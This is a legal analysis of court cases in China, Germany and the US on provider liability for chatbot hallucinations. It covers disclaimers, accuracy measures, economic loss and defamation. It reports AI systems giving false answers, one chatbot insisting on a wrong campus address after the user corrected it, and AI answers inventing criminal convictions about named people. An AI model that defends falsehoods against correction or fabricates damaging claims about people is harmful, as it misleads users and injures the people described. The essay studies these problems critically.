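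Bo and colleagues deliberately left out questions that people either know the answer to or don't, which is the kind Liang asked. People can recheck a logical argument by thinking it through again, but they can't work out that way whether a college has a campus in a particular town. For that kind of question, a warning is useful only if it leads people to check another source. Neither experiment measured whether warnings did so, because one used tasks whose answers people could not easily look up and the other had people read an article and give their opinions.

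Two weaker surveys suggest the same thing. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people fifteen chatbot answers about health problems. Depending on the answer, 50% to 89% said they would seek a second opinion when it had a disclaimer, and 41% to 88% when it didn't. The answers also differed in accuracy and subject, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of the disclaimers. However, 36% of participants thought that a false reassurance about a headache with disturbed vision was accurate, which does show the risk.

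*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) collected 378 ratings from 52 people and found no significant effect from placing a disclaimer at the top, at the bottom or in bold. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.40 for the bold version and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, so the question probably didn't measure influence very well.

More specific warnings may at least get people's attention. For *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that uses a second AI model to check each answer and mark passages that may be invented, overconfident or otherwise risky. Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried it for two weeks. Nearly all said they had become more aware of the risks, but the researchers could not show that this awareness had clearly changed their behaviour.

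According to Song and Wang, the court thought that reviewing the accuracy of every answer would exceed the company's current technical ability. Verifying every fact would exceed it, but a small research team was able to check every answer for warning signs. A provider with far greater resources could probably do the same, though it would cost money and raise some false alarms.

Notices are still useful, since they cost almost nothing and help some users. Liang did check his chatbot's answer, though the notice may not have prompted him. But a court should hesitate to treat a general notice as strong evidence of care when there is so little sign that people act on it. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told Xinhua that it would be unrealistic to hold developers responsible for the accuracy of everything their models generate. He added that developers should not use this as an excuse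 and must warn users so that blind trust does not lead to harm. If warnings do not prevent such harm, most of the protection has to come from better answers.

### Measures to improve accuracy

The history of Article 4(5) supports the court's view that the article requires effort rather than perfect answers. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration published in April 2023 would have required generated content to be true and accurate, but the final version, published in July, dropped this. A judge who held providers liable for every false answer would be restoring that requirement.

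The court accepted several pieces of evidence that the company had made enough effort. The company used retrieval-augmented generation and several layers of safeguards, and its model had completed the state's security assessment and filing. The court also considered that the service was a conventional one for writing text and finding information.

The security filing is the weakest evidence of accuracy. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires it for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and regulators are mainly concerned with other risks. Four of the five risk categories in the standards committee's document concern matters such as prohibited political content, discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of other people's rights. The fifth covers inaccurate and unreliable content in services with special safety needs, such as medical information.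 A filing therefore shows that a company was allowed to offer its chatbot, but little about how often the chatbot was wrong about colleges.

Retrieval is much better evidence, but the accounts say only that the company had adopted the technique, not whether the chatbot used it to answer Liang. A company might have an excellent retrieval system that its chatbot seldom uses. The company's logs could have shown whether the chatbot used retrieval for Liang's query. A claimant who can obtain such logs should ask what the system did with the disputed query, as well as what techniques the company uses in general.

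Companies could also end up setting the court's standard for themselves. CTILS reports that a provider must adopt industry-standard measures to bring the reliability of its service up to the market average. The court presumably meant that a provider should do what competent competitors do, since a literal average would put roughly half of all providers in breach, however good they were. But under that test, no provider would be at fault if they all did too little.

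In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. The owner argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios. Judge Learned Hand found the tugs unseaworthy. He reasoned that common practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care but cannot be the final measure of it, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device.

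For chatbot companies in 2025, the equivalent of the missing radio was a model that declined questions it could not answer. Some models already did this much more often than others, but few companies had made it a priority, so a court looking only for common practice would not have required it. Common practice was also not very reliable. A February 2025 report by a Tsinghua University team, cited by Xinhua, found that several popular models hallucinated at rates above 19% in a test of factual accuracy.

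The court's approach has some merit. Judges are not engineers, and a judge who chooses a technique based on one expert's evidence may well choose a bad one. With an industry standard, companies also know in advance what they have to do. And when a chatbot declines to answer, users lose correct answers along with false ones.

Judge Xiao Wan's explanation to Xinhua suggests a better test. Xiao said that a court should examine whether the developer used measures that were both common in the industry and proven to be effective. Under this test, a company could not rely on a popular technique that does not work, but it would not have to use an effective technique that nobody has adopted. A court could instead ask whether a measure was available, affordable and proven at the time, and treat industry practice only as evidence of this. The wording of Article 4(5) allows this approach, since it requires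 "effective" measures and does not mention common ones.

Tao Qian's suggestions in *Legal Daily* show how many measures a court could examine. The technical ones include cleaning training data, testing and tuning the model, and adding keyword lists, classifiers, external safeguards, trusted knowledge bases and retrieval. Tao also thinks platforms should let users report errors easily and should then check and correct them. Not every chatbot needs all of these measures, but a company that can show only a disclaimer and a search function has done rather little.

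### Health, counselling and companionship

The court wanted services in fields that affect users' lives or mental health to adopt stricter technical measures and special safety protections. CTILS gives health care, psychological counselling and emotional companionship as examples. The dynamic system explains this well enough, because a wrong answer can do much greater harm in these fields, and people who are ill, distressed or lonely are often less able to question what they read.

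The summaries do not describe the extra measures. For health care, a court might expect a curated medical database, testing by clinicians and a way of directing people with dangerous symptoms to a doctor. A companionship chatbot can harm a lonely user without making any factual mistake, for instance by encouraging them to withdraw from other people, and better retrieval would not prevent this.

China has since adopted specific rules for companionship services. Five government departments issued interim measures on human-like interactive AI services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by Duan Zhichao and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun (2026), describes them as the first Chinese rules to target the risk that human-like behaviour will manipulate users, with special restrictions on AI that maintains an emotional relationship. A court can now look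 to these measures when deciding what care such a service owes.

In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticise the new rules for unclear definitions, for not being clear enough about which companies they regulate, and for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable people. They would also take users' mental condition into account and require risk assessments in advance. Mental condition is clearly relevant, but a company would have to monitor intimate conversations closely to assess it, which creates a serious privacy problem.

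### Four requests

The duties demand quite different things depending on what somebody asks. The following table applies them to four requests to a general-purpose chatbot:

| Request | Duties that matter most | Evidence a provider would want to have |
|---|---|---|
| The address of a campus | General notice; ordinary accuracy measures | A visible notice in the interface; a log of a working search |
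| The deadline for an application | The same, and arguably an immediate warning | A dated official source, or advice to check one |
| The dose of a drug | Immediate warning; perhaps stricter technical measures | A warning beside the answer; medical sources and test results |
| A text promoting terrorism | Strict review | Filters, a record of refusals and test results |

A mistake about a deadline can be far worse than one about an address. A candidate who trusts the wrong deadline may lose a year, rather than the afternoon lost by going to the wrong campus, and discover the error only when it is too late. Deadlines also change every year, so a model's training text is likely to contain several old ones. A careful provider would therefore have the chatbot give a date only if it has found a current official page, and otherwise tell the user where to look. On Song and Wang's narrower account,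 the provider would not have to give an immediate warning, because nobody's safety is at stake. But on the broader account in 浙江法治报, a candidate who missed the deadline could argue fairly convincingly that the general notice was not enough.

For the drug dose, both accounts suggest that the provider must warn the user immediately, but it is less clear whether it must also meet the stricter technical standard. According to CTILS, the duty to warn depends on the question, while the stricter standard depends on whether the service extends to a specialised field. A company that calls its chatbot general-purpose could therefore argue that it only has to warn, even if thousands of people ask it about medicines every day. Just under half of Denecke and Gabarron's participants had already used a chatbot for medical advice, so companies should expect such questions. A court should consider how people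 use the service and whether the company encourages that use, and give little weight to what the company calls the product.

The request for a terrorist text is an easier case, at least in principle. The provider has to block it, and a notice that the content may be inaccurate would be no defence. If a user got past the filter after hours of trying, the provider would still be at fault under Cheng's duty of result, but under a strict duty of conduct a judge could consider how good the filter was. On either view, that user would struggle to prove a loss.

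### When the chatbot insists

The summaries mention that the chatbot continued to generate replies defending its answer after Liang corrected it, but they do not discuss whether this affected the company's fault. That question deserved separate attention, because a general notice that answers may be wrong is much less effective when the chatbot responds to a user's objection by repeating that the campus exists. A less determined user might have believed the reply and applied.

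A provider cannot fix a chatbot's persistence in wrong answers by making it back down whenever a user objects, because users are often wrong too. In Tran's experiments, one small model abandoned most of its right answers when told only that they were wrong. A law that penalized providers whenever a chatbot stood by its answer would encourage them to build chatbots that agree with users even when the users are wrong, which would also mislead people.

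Softer language may not be enough either. Denecke and Gabarron compared confident and tentative chatbot answers and found that people generally thought the chatbot sounded confident in both. It would be more useful for the chatbot to search again when a user disputes a factual statement. If it finds an official source, it can correct the answer or support it with evidence. If it finds nothing, it should say that it cannot confirm the answer. In Liang's case, a second search could have led to the college's own website.

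The company could reply that Liang sent his objection to a program, so nobody at the company knew about the mistake. That is a fair response to the claim that it knowingly left a false statement uncorrected, and it is one reason Tao proposes a proper complaints channel. But it is a weak response to a complaint about design, because developers know that models sometimes defend false answers and can decide in advance what happens when a user objects. Liang would have had a stronger case on fault if he had shown that the company's own tests revealed this behaviour and that a second search would usually have corrected the answer.

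## Loss and causation: what the user would have had to prove

Even if the company had been careless, Liang would have needed to prove at least one of the losses he alleged: the missed chance to apply, the cost of checking, or the cost of suing. 浙江法治报 reports that he gave the court no valid evidence of any of them. The lack of evidence was enough to defeat the tort claim, but the type of loss also made it harder to show that the company had acted wrongfully.

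### Pure economic loss

The court classed Liang's alleged losses as pure economic loss because none of them came from an injury to an absolute right, a right that everyone must respect, such as ownership, bodily integrity or reputation.

The English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972) shows how the distinction can affect compensation. Contractors digging up a road carelessly cut the power cable to a steelworks. The power cut damaged the metal in the furnace, and the Court of Appeal awarded £368 for the damage and £400 for the lost profit on that batch. The steelworks also claimed £1,767 for four more batches it could have processed during the power cut. The court refused that claim because the loss did not follow from damage to the steelworks' property.

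One reason for this caution is the number of possible claimants. A power cut can cost thousands of businesses money, so a moment's carelessness could lead to claims far out of proportion to the carelessness. People in a market economy also lawfully cause each other economic loss all the time. A new restaurant may take half its neighbour's customers and owe the neighbour nothing. And one person's loss is often another's gain, as when an applicant misses a college place and somebody else gets it.

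The worry about the number of people misled applies only partly to chatbots. A false answer in a private conversation normally misleads one user, whereas a newspaper's mistake can mislead all its readers. But a model can give the same false answer to thousands of people, so a provider's total liability would still be hard to predict.

Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code protects "civil rights and interests" without ranking them. Chinese lawyers took the distinction between rights and purely financial interests largely from German law, which lists the rights it protects against careless injury (life, body, health, freedom, property and similar rights) and leaves out purely financial interests. Because of this distinction, the Hangzhou court looked for a breach of the duty of care before calling the company's conduct wrongful.

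Courts compensate some people who lose money by relying on careless statements. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an advertising agency lost more than £17,000 after a bank gave a favourable reference for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords accepted that a person who takes on responsibility for a statement can owe a duty to whoever relies on it. The agency still lost its case, because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility". In China, a 2007 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court makes accounting firms liable in some cases to people who reasonably relied on a false audit report.

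A notice that a chatbot's answers are for reference only works much like the bank's disclaimer. An auditor also examines one particular company and signs the result, whereas a general-purpose chatbot answers whatever anybody asks. So it seems right that a user who has lost only money should have to prove more than that the answer was false.

### The losses Liang alleged

To prove the missed chance, Liang could have produced the candidate's examination score, the lowest score the college accepted that year, and the list of colleges the candidate had applied to. These would have shown whether the college was missing from the list and whether the candidate could have got in.

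The cost of checking is easier to believe, since Liang certainly looked up the correct information. But looking at a college's website takes only time, and the app told users to check its answers. Anyone who follows that advice spends this time even when the answer is right. His best argument would have been that the chatbot's insistence made him check more than usual, though this may have taken only a few extra minutes.

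The cost of suing cannot establish a loss by itself, or every claimant would have one. The court fee was also small, since the standard fee for a claim of up to ¥10,000 is ¥50, and the losing party normally pays it.

A better version of this argument would rely on the fact that the chatbot itself had suggested the lawsuit. The China Consumers Association warned in August 2026 that general-purpose chatbots sometimes make baseless promises to cover consumers' losses or overconfident predictions about lawsuits, and that consumers may lose money if they rely on these when deciding about refunds or litigation. A user who hired a lawyer because a chatbot had invented a legal rule could at least prove the expense with the lawyer's bill. Liang would have had to prove that he sued because of the chatbot's suggestion, but 杭州日报 describes him as suing in a fit of anger.

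### Adequate causation

The adequate causation test goes back to Johannes von Kries, a German physiologist who wrote about probability and law in the 1880s. In his best-known example, a coachman falls asleep, the coach strays off its route, and lightning kills the passenger. The passenger would have survived if the coachman had stayed awake, so his sleep was a condition of the death. But a coachman's sleep does not ordinarily make a lightning strike more likely, so it was not an adequate cause. If the passenger had died because the coach overturned, the coachman's sleep would have been an adequate cause, because it makes that kind of accident more likely.

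Liang's claim about the missed chance failed on the first half of this test. The false answer had not materially influenced the decision about where to apply, so it was not a condition of the alleged loss.

The conversation supports that finding. Liang disputed the answer as soon as he found the mistake, and he had the official admissions information before the conversation ended. Someone could have lost the chance to apply because of the false answer only if they had made a decision or missed a deadline before learning the truth. The public accounts do not mention any such decision or missed deadline.

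However, the finding does not cover the cost of checking. The false answer may well have caused some of that cost, even though it had no effect on the application. That part of the claim failed because Liang did not prove the cost and the court found no fault.

### An applicant who missed a deadline

An invented example shows what a stronger claimant could prove. Suppose an applicant, Zhao, asks a general-purpose chatbot when a college's late application round closes. The chatbot gives the deadline as 5 p.m. on 12 July, but the real deadline is 10 July. Zhao tries to apply on 11 July and finds the round closed. The college admitted every applicant with Zhao's score or lower, so Zhao would almost certainly have got a place. Instead, Zhao repeats the final year of school and pays ¥15,000 in fees.

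Zhao can prove the loss with a receipt. The college's tuition fees do not count, because Zhao has only postponed paying them. Lost earnings from starting work a year later might count, but they would be much harder to calculate.

The case for causation also looks strong. The chat record contains the false date, and a calendar entry for 12 July shows that Zhao believed it. Giving someone a late date for a deadline ordinarily makes them miss it. The company would argue that Zhao caused the loss by ignoring the notice and failing to check. A court could respond by reducing the damages under Article 1173, perhaps by a third, to ¥10,000, while still accepting that the answer contributed to the loss.

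The outcome would be less clear if Zhao had had only a 60% chance of admission. Chinese courts generally require proof that a fact is highly probable, so a judge might find that Zhao had not proved the loss of a place. French courts can compensate for the lost chance itself, which would be worth 60% of ¥15,000, or ¥9,000. China's Civil Code has no general rule allowing this.

Two Chinese scholars have proposed limits that could make such claims harder. Xu argues that providers should not pay for downstream damage, meaning the further consequences of unlawful content their models generate. Zhu would decide which interests the law protects by how direct the injury is. Both address harm to the person a false statement describes, and their limits would work badly for someone the statement misleads. Misleading statements nearly always cause harm through a decision made by the person who believes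 them. If that made the harm too indirect, almost nobody could recover for relying on bad information.

Zhao would still have trouble proving a wrongful act. A missed college place is not property, and the ¥15,000 is pure economic loss, so Zhao would have to show a breach of duty, as Liang did. Zhao might instead rely on a right to education. In the *Qi Yuling* case of 2001, a court in Shandong awarded nearly ¥100,000 to a woman whose classmate had used her name to take her college place. The Supreme People's Court had advised that the defendants had infringed her constitutional right to education, but it withdrew that advice in 2008. The case also involved deliberate impersonation, so it would be weak support for a claim about a careless answer.

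The whole claim could therefore still fail on fault. If the company had displayed the same notices as Liang's provider and used the same techniques, a court that followed the Hangzhou judgment closely might well find it not at fault. Zhao's best reply is that a deadline deserved more care than a campus address. The Supreme People's Court's Opinions leave room for this argument. According to Sun Haoliang (2026), a law professor writing in *Legal Daily*, they ask courts to judge fault by factors that include the setting in which people use a system, its potential risks, and whether the company could technically have prevented the harm.

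The Opinions may also make fault easier to prove. Cheng Zijiao (2026) explains in the newspaper 新京报 that if a party refuses without good reason to produce documents or electronic data it holds, a court may accept the other side's claim that the material is unfavourable to that party. Zhao could ask for the logs that show whether the chatbot had searched for the deadline. *People's Court Daily*, in a 2026 article on the drafting of the Opinions, adds that judges must guide the parties on what evidence to produce. Neither rule would have helped Liang much in proving loss, because he, not the company, would have had any receipts and application records.

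### Breach of the user agreement

Liang accepted a user agreement when he registered, so he could have sued the company for breaking it. A contract claim would have avoided two of his difficulties, because Article 577 of the Civil Code generally makes a party liable for failing to perform even if it was not careless, and contract law routinely compensates purely financial loss.

But Liang would first have had to identify a term that the company had broken. Companies rarely promise that everything their chatbots generate will be true. If the agreement promised only a service that tries to give useful answers, the company owed a duty of conduct, and the judges would again have had to ask whether it had taken reasonable care. Article 584 also limits damages to loss that the breach caused and that the company could have foreseen when it made the contract. Liang would again have failed to prove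 loss. Zhao would have a stronger case on loss but would still need to identify a term that the company had broken.

If Liang's question was for his sibling, as City News Service reports, he faced a further problem because any missed chance belonged to the sibling, who was not a party to Liang's contract.

User agreements often limit liability too. Suppose Zhao's agreement capped damages at ¥100. If the cap was valid, Zhao would receive ¥100 of the ¥15,000, even after proving everything else. The Civil Code gives Zhao several ways to attack such a clause:

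- Under Article 496, a company that uses standard terms has to draw reasonable attention to clauses that limit its liability. If it does not, the customer can argue that the clause never became part of the contract.
- Article 497 makes a standard term void if it unreasonably reduces the company's liability or removes one of the customer's main rights.
- Article 506 makes void any clause that excludes liability for personal injury, or for property loss that a party causes intentionally or through gross negligence.

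A liability cap of ¥100 might be reasonable for a free service that answers questions about anything, but it would be harder to defend in a paid college-advice app. A sentence such as "answers are for reference only" may protect the company better. It is harder to challenge than a cap because it describes what the company agreed to supply, whereas a cap limits what the company pays for failing to supply it.

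### Consumer law

Chinese consumer law requires businesses to give true and clear answers when consumers ask about the quality and use of their goods or services. The China Consumers Association cites this duty when discussing merchants' own customer-service bots, and says merchants cannot use notices to reduce their legal responsibility unreasonably. Liang had asked about a college, not about anything the chatbot's provider sold. The duty would fit much better if a user asked whether an app could book a restaurant table and the app wrongly said yes.

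Consumers can also claim extra damages for fraud, normally three times the price they paid and at least ¥500. The minimum could make such a claim attractive to users of free services, though it is debatable whether they have bought anything. Intention is a larger obstacle, because a business commits fraud only if it knowingly misleads a customer, and a company whose model invents a campus does not know about that particular falsehood. A company that advertised its chatbot as reliable for college applications, when its own tests showed that it was not, would be much more vulnerable to a fraud claim.

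The Opinions do not appear to have given users an easier way to claim. The consumer provisions that *People's Court Daily* described on 8 September 2026 concern unfair price differences set by algorithms, and sellers who use AI to impersonate celebrities. Neither resembles the case of a user who loses money because of a wrong answer.

### Which findings decided the case

The user proved no loss, and that was enough to defeat the tort claim, whatever the court decided about the company's notices or whether the chatbot was a product. Only a different finding about the promise would have changed the result by itself.

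The reasoning on fault was therefore not necessary for the result, but it was more than a passing remark, because the court treated the absence of fault as enough to defeat the claim. Judge Xiao Wan also told Xinhua, in the report that 浙江法治报 printed, that the court hoped sound judgments would lead developers and platforms to raise their standards of information. But the judges set out the duty of care in a case where a stricter standard would have made no difference to either party. A court deciding whether someone like Zhao bears a loss of ¥15,000 has good reason to reconsider how much weight to give a general notice and a search function.

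The court's reasons for treating Liang's losses cautiously would not apply if a wrong answer injured or killed somebody, because life and health are absolute rights. Song and Wang, writing for CTILS, ask what extra precautions a provider would have to take if a hallucination caused mental harm or death, especially to children, elderly people or other vulnerable people.

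## False statements about other people: when providers have been held liable

Reputation is an absolute right, like life and health. The caution about pure economic loss that counted against Liang therefore does not apply when a chatbot falsely calls someone a criminal. Courts in China and Germany have ruled against providers over such falsehoods, but an American judge rejected a similar claim.

### Victims, readers and questions

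Liang had accepted a user agreement, and the app had warned him that its answers might be wrong. When a chatbot tells a user something false about another person, that person has usually accepted no terms and seen no warning. Checking the answer doesn't help them either, because they already know the truth and may never learn that anyone received the answer.

A warning can still matter if it makes readers less likely to believe the answer. Xu Wei reasons that a false statement damages a reputation only if readers believe it, so a court should consider how the technology works, what ordinary users think of it and what the interface displays. Since people increasingly trust chatbots, Xu would treat the false text as initial evidence of harm and let the provider try to prove otherwise. That seems fair, because the victim cannot find out who read the answer or what they thought of it.

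Reputation is what other people think of someone, so at least one other person must learn of the statement, a requirement lawyers call publication. Cheng Xiao (2026), in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任*, applies it to private chats. If a stranger asks about an actor and the chatbot invents a penalty for tax evasion, the provider has published a falsehood. If the actor asks, Cheng thinks there is normally no publication, unless others saw the answer or were quite likely to get it, as they might be with a celebrity. Some American scholars would count the actor's own chat too, because anybody could have asked the same question. Cheng replies that users phrase their questions differently and developers keep changing their models, so one person's answer is weak evidence of what others received.

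Whether an answer is a statement of fact can also depend on how the user worded the question. Cheng borrows an example about a man called Brian Lee from three American scholars. A chatbot that accuses Lee of robbery makes a factual claim if the user asked what crimes Lee had committed, but not if the user asked for a story in which Lee robs someone. The answer is harder to classify if the user asked for facts to support the claim that Lee committed a robbery, since the user may want fiction or may already believe the accusation.

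### The Nanjing lawyer

Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, often searched for his own name on the Chinese search engine Baidu. In September 2024, according to Red Star News, he found that Baidu's search suggestions included questions about how long his sentence was and when he had left prison, although he had never been in prison. Baidu also had a panel called "AI智能回答" ("AI smart answer"), where a model answered searches. Its answers about Li were sometimes correct. In response to a search about how long he had been out of prison, it answered that the question was probably based on a misunderstanding and that he was still practising law.

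On 30 September the search was "how many years was lawyer Li Xiaoliang sentenced to". The panel's answer was three years, for causing an explosion, and it included a photograph of Li in his lawyer's gown.

The answer linked to a document titled as a criminal judgment against a Li Xiaoliang for causing an explosion. Baidu later argued that its model could not reliably tell people with the same name apart, and had matched the lawyer's photograph to a source about a namesake. By this account, it was a retrieval failure, because the system attached a genuine document to the wrong man. *People's Court Daily* instead reports that the AI fabricated the criminal sentence and that no real judgment existed.

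*People's Court Daily* reports that Li promptly sent the company a lawyer's letter and a complaint by email, and that the company did not deal with them. Red Star News, which cites the judgment, dates the letter to 27 September, three days before the answer about the explosion, so the letter presumably concerned the earlier suggestions and answers. It reports that Li also complained through Baidu's advertising hotline and a Beijing government hotline. Baidu replied, but Li said that it had not blocked the material, or that the material came back after Baidu claimed to have dealt with it.

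Li sued in the People's Court of Nanjing's Jiangbei New Area. He wanted Baidu to delete the false content and pay more than ¥450,000 for lost working time, emotional distress and lost business. According to *Legal Daily*, he also wanted an apology at the top of Baidu's homepage for eight months.

Baidu argued that hallucinations were unpredictable at that stage of the technology, and that the law should protect it as a neutral supplier of technical services. It also blamed the search terms, arguing that the system had given more weight to "how many years" and Li's name than to the word "lawyer". Li replied that he would never have searched for his own conviction and had only clicked on a phrase that Baidu recommended. His reply is strong because it means that Baidu's own page supplied the search terms that Baidu blamed.

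The court found that Baidu had infringed Li's reputation. The photograph made it clear whom the text was about, and a false conviction would inevitably lower people's opinion of a lawyer. But the court found that the search suggestions did not infringe his rights. Baidu had already removed the false answer, so the court saw no need to order its deletion. It rejected his entire claim for money because he had not proved his losses. It ordered a written apology, partly to avoid spreading the matter further online.

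Baidu appealed, and the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment no later than 9 May 2026, when Li discussed the outcome with reporters.

### Producer and publisher

Baidu's argument about neutrality depended on the rules for online platforms in Articles 1195 to 1197 of the Civil Code. If a user posts a libel on a forum, the forum's operator is normally liable only if it knew or should have known about the post, or failed to act after the victim notified it. (The Supreme People's Court's Opinions have since added a notice rule for AI disputes.)

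The Nanjing court held that the AI panel had moved from "information integration" to "content output". A traditional search engine lists pages that other people wrote, but Baidu's system had combined and processed information into a new statement and displayed it publicly. According to *Workers' Daily*, the ruling treats the provider as the producer and publisher of the content, with a heavier duty to review it and control the risks. Cheng had argued for a similar conclusion in March 2026. The platform rules assume that somebody else wrote the text, which was not the case here.

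The reported reasoning on fault is weaker. The first court found Baidu at fault because it had used AI to combine the text and the photograph, but the accounts do not identify a precaution that Baidu should have taken and didn't. If producing a damaging falsehood is enough to prove fault, the rule is very close to strict liability.

Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University in Nanjing, gives a better reason in *People's Court Daily*, arguing that a company that offers AI answers to the public should foresee trouble with subjects such as privacy and criminal records. Xu says the company should also have filters, fact checks and quick correction that match the available technology. Other scholars cited in *Legal Daily* would require a system to check an authoritative database or several independent sources before linking a person with a crime. On that view, Baidu's mistake was answering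 without first checking that the man in the document was the man in the photograph.

Cheng's own test for fault gives a less certain result. Cheng compares the provider of a chatbot that searches the web to someone who republishes other people's information and must take reasonable steps to verify it. Giving a real, working link to a source would normally meet that duty, while an invented link would show carelessness. But if Baidu's link led to a genuine judgment about someone with the same name as Li, the source was sound and the error was in connecting it to Li, which Cheng's test does not really address.

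Baidu was supposed to apologise within ten days of the judgment taking effect, but did so only after Li applied for enforcement. By 22 September 2026 he had received a letter in which Baidu said that it respected the judgment and that hallucinations were then hard to avoid anywhere in the world. Baidu had also applied for a retrial, and Li did not yet know whether the court would grant one.

Baidu's chatbot had stopped answering questions about Li. When a Red Star News reporter asked who he was, it replied that it had found nothing directly relevant, though it answered questions about other lawyers. Blocking a name is an easy way to prevent a repeat, but it also hides true information that a lawyer's clients might want, and it may affect everyone else called Li Xiaoliang.

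### Why Li won and Liang lost

The Nanjing and Hangzhou cases differ mainly because different rights were at stake. A false statement that a lawyer was convicted injures the lawyer's reputation as soon as others read it, whereas a false statement about a campus harms a user only if it leads to some further loss. Article 4 of the Interim Measures also treats the two kinds of error differently, forbidding infringement of other people's reputation but requiring only effective measures to improve accuracy.

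That prohibition does not necessarily make providers liable for every defamatory answer. Cheng's article treats providers' statutory duties as duties of conduct, because compensation depends on fault. Cheng's comment on Liang's case was stricter, describing the duty about prohibited content as a duty of result.

Neither claimant won money, because neither could prove a loss. Li's claim still succeeded because an apology can repair harm to reputation even when no financial loss is proven. An apology to Liang would have made little sense, since the company had not harmed his reputation.

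The provider's control is a less convincing explanation for the different outcomes. The Hangzhou company had built its own model, so it had at least as much influence over that model as Baidu had over its panel. Yet the Hangzhou judges accepted that providers cannot sufficiently foresee or control what their models generate, while the Nanjing judges rejected almost the same argument. In a commentary for *Workers' Daily*, Zhao Ang reconciles the decisions by asking whether each provider's care matched its control and how deeply it had processed the information. But the depth of processing hardly distinguishes the cases, because both systems wrote their own answers.

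Control does help explain the results if it means control over a type of risk. A provider can't easily keep an accurate list of every campus in China, but its software can recognise a question about a named person's prison sentence and handle it with special care. Baidu had also chosen to add photographs, which removed any doubt about which Li Xiaoliang the answer was about.

The Nanjing court called the AI panel a public online space, whereas Liang was using a private chat. The difference matters because a claim about reputation requires that other people saw the statement. The accounts describe only Li's own search, which Cheng would not normally count as publication, so the court may have presumed that others saw the answer too. The suggestions make that plausible, because search engines usually base them on what other people type. But Liang would have had no defamation claim even if his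 answer had been public, because a false statement about a campus does not reflect badly on him.

Li's failed complaints make Baidu look worse, but they were probably not decisive. If Baidu published the answer itself, it could be liable as soon as the answer appeared, before anyone complained. Liang had also objected, though only to the chatbot. Complaints will matter more when the first false answer was unavoidable and the provider lets the model repeat it for months.

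### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The American case began in 2023, when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link. After further requests, it falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its funds. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish* reports that he found the accusation was false within about an hour and a half and never published it.

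Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled against him on several grounds, any of which would have been a serious obstacle:

- No reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, so it was not defamatory.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent.
- As a public figure he had to prove "actual malice", and he had not.
- He had suffered no actual damage, and could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked for a correction or retraction.

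The warnings mattered to the first two findings. OpenAI's expert testified that the output contained warnings, contradictions and other signs that it was unreliable. That testimony is persuasive in the case of Riehl, who had watched ChatGPT fail to open the document and then describe its contents anyway. It would be less persuasive for a reader who asked a single question and got a confident answer. A newspaper could hardly escape liability by printing on every page that some of its stories might be false. The experiment by Spearing and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's standard notice did not significantly reduce readers' trust.

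On negligence, Walters' lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people at random. Cason replied that publishers are not negligent merely because they know they can make mistakes. She relied on OpenAI's extensive warnings and on expert evidence that it led the industry in reducing errors. Her reasoning is close to the Hangzhou court's and shares its weakness of measuring a company against its own industry. Under the lawyer's argument, though, every provider of a general-purpose chatbot would be negligent from launch.

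Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The US Supreme Court introduced the requirement in 1964 to protect criticism of public officials. It is hard to apply to a chatbot, since nobody at OpenAI knew that ChatGPT had mentioned Walters. A public figure might have a better chance of proving actual malice if the chatbot repeated the falsehood after they had sent the company a clear complaint. A private person like Li would not normally need to prove it to establish liability.

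In *Walters*, a third party, Riehl, saw the text, but the case failed because Riehl had good reason to disbelieve ChatGPT and soon did. Cheng uses the case to illustrate the problem of publication, mistakenly assuming that Walters was probably the only person who saw the text.

In the United States, an argument like Baidu's claim of neutrality would rest on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability as publishers of information that somebody else provided. Cheng's survey of the scholarship finds no agreement on whether Section 230 covers generative AI. Under one proposal, a service that shows extracts from web pages would probably be protected, while a model that writes new text would not. Protection would be uncertain for systems that use retrieval, such as Baidu's panel, because they can add claims that the retrieved documents do not contain.

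*Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, published by Cai in October 2026, compares four decisions from China, Germany and the United States, including *Walters* and the Hangzhou case. Cai concludes that courts increasingly hold providers responsible for managing and reducing the risk of hallucinations. That is right if it means that courts examine what providers have done about the risk. It does not mean that providers usually lose, since the provider won in both *Walters* and the Hangzhou case.

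### German orders against repetition

The German dispute most like Li's concerns Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had falsely stated on the social network X that taxpayers funded Campact, a German campaigning organisation that relies on donations. On 23 September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction prohibiting xAI from repeating the claim. That October, the Chinese newspaper 21世纪经济报道 described the dispute as Germany's first AI hallucination case.

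The Hamburg court held xAI responsible because the company had adopted the statement as its own on Grok's account. This reasoning resembles the Nanjing court's view of Baidu as a publisher and the later German ruling on Google's AI summaries. However, the Hamburg order was provisional and awarded Campact no damages.

An injunction is easier to justify than damages when a company has been careful, because it governs future conduct and German law does not require the claimant to prove carelessness. Chinese law is similar. Cheng notes that under Article 995 of the Civil Code, victims can demand an end to an infringement of reputation without showing fault or loss. Someone in Li's position could therefore ask a Chinese court to stop a false answer even if the provider had taken every reasonable step to prevent it.

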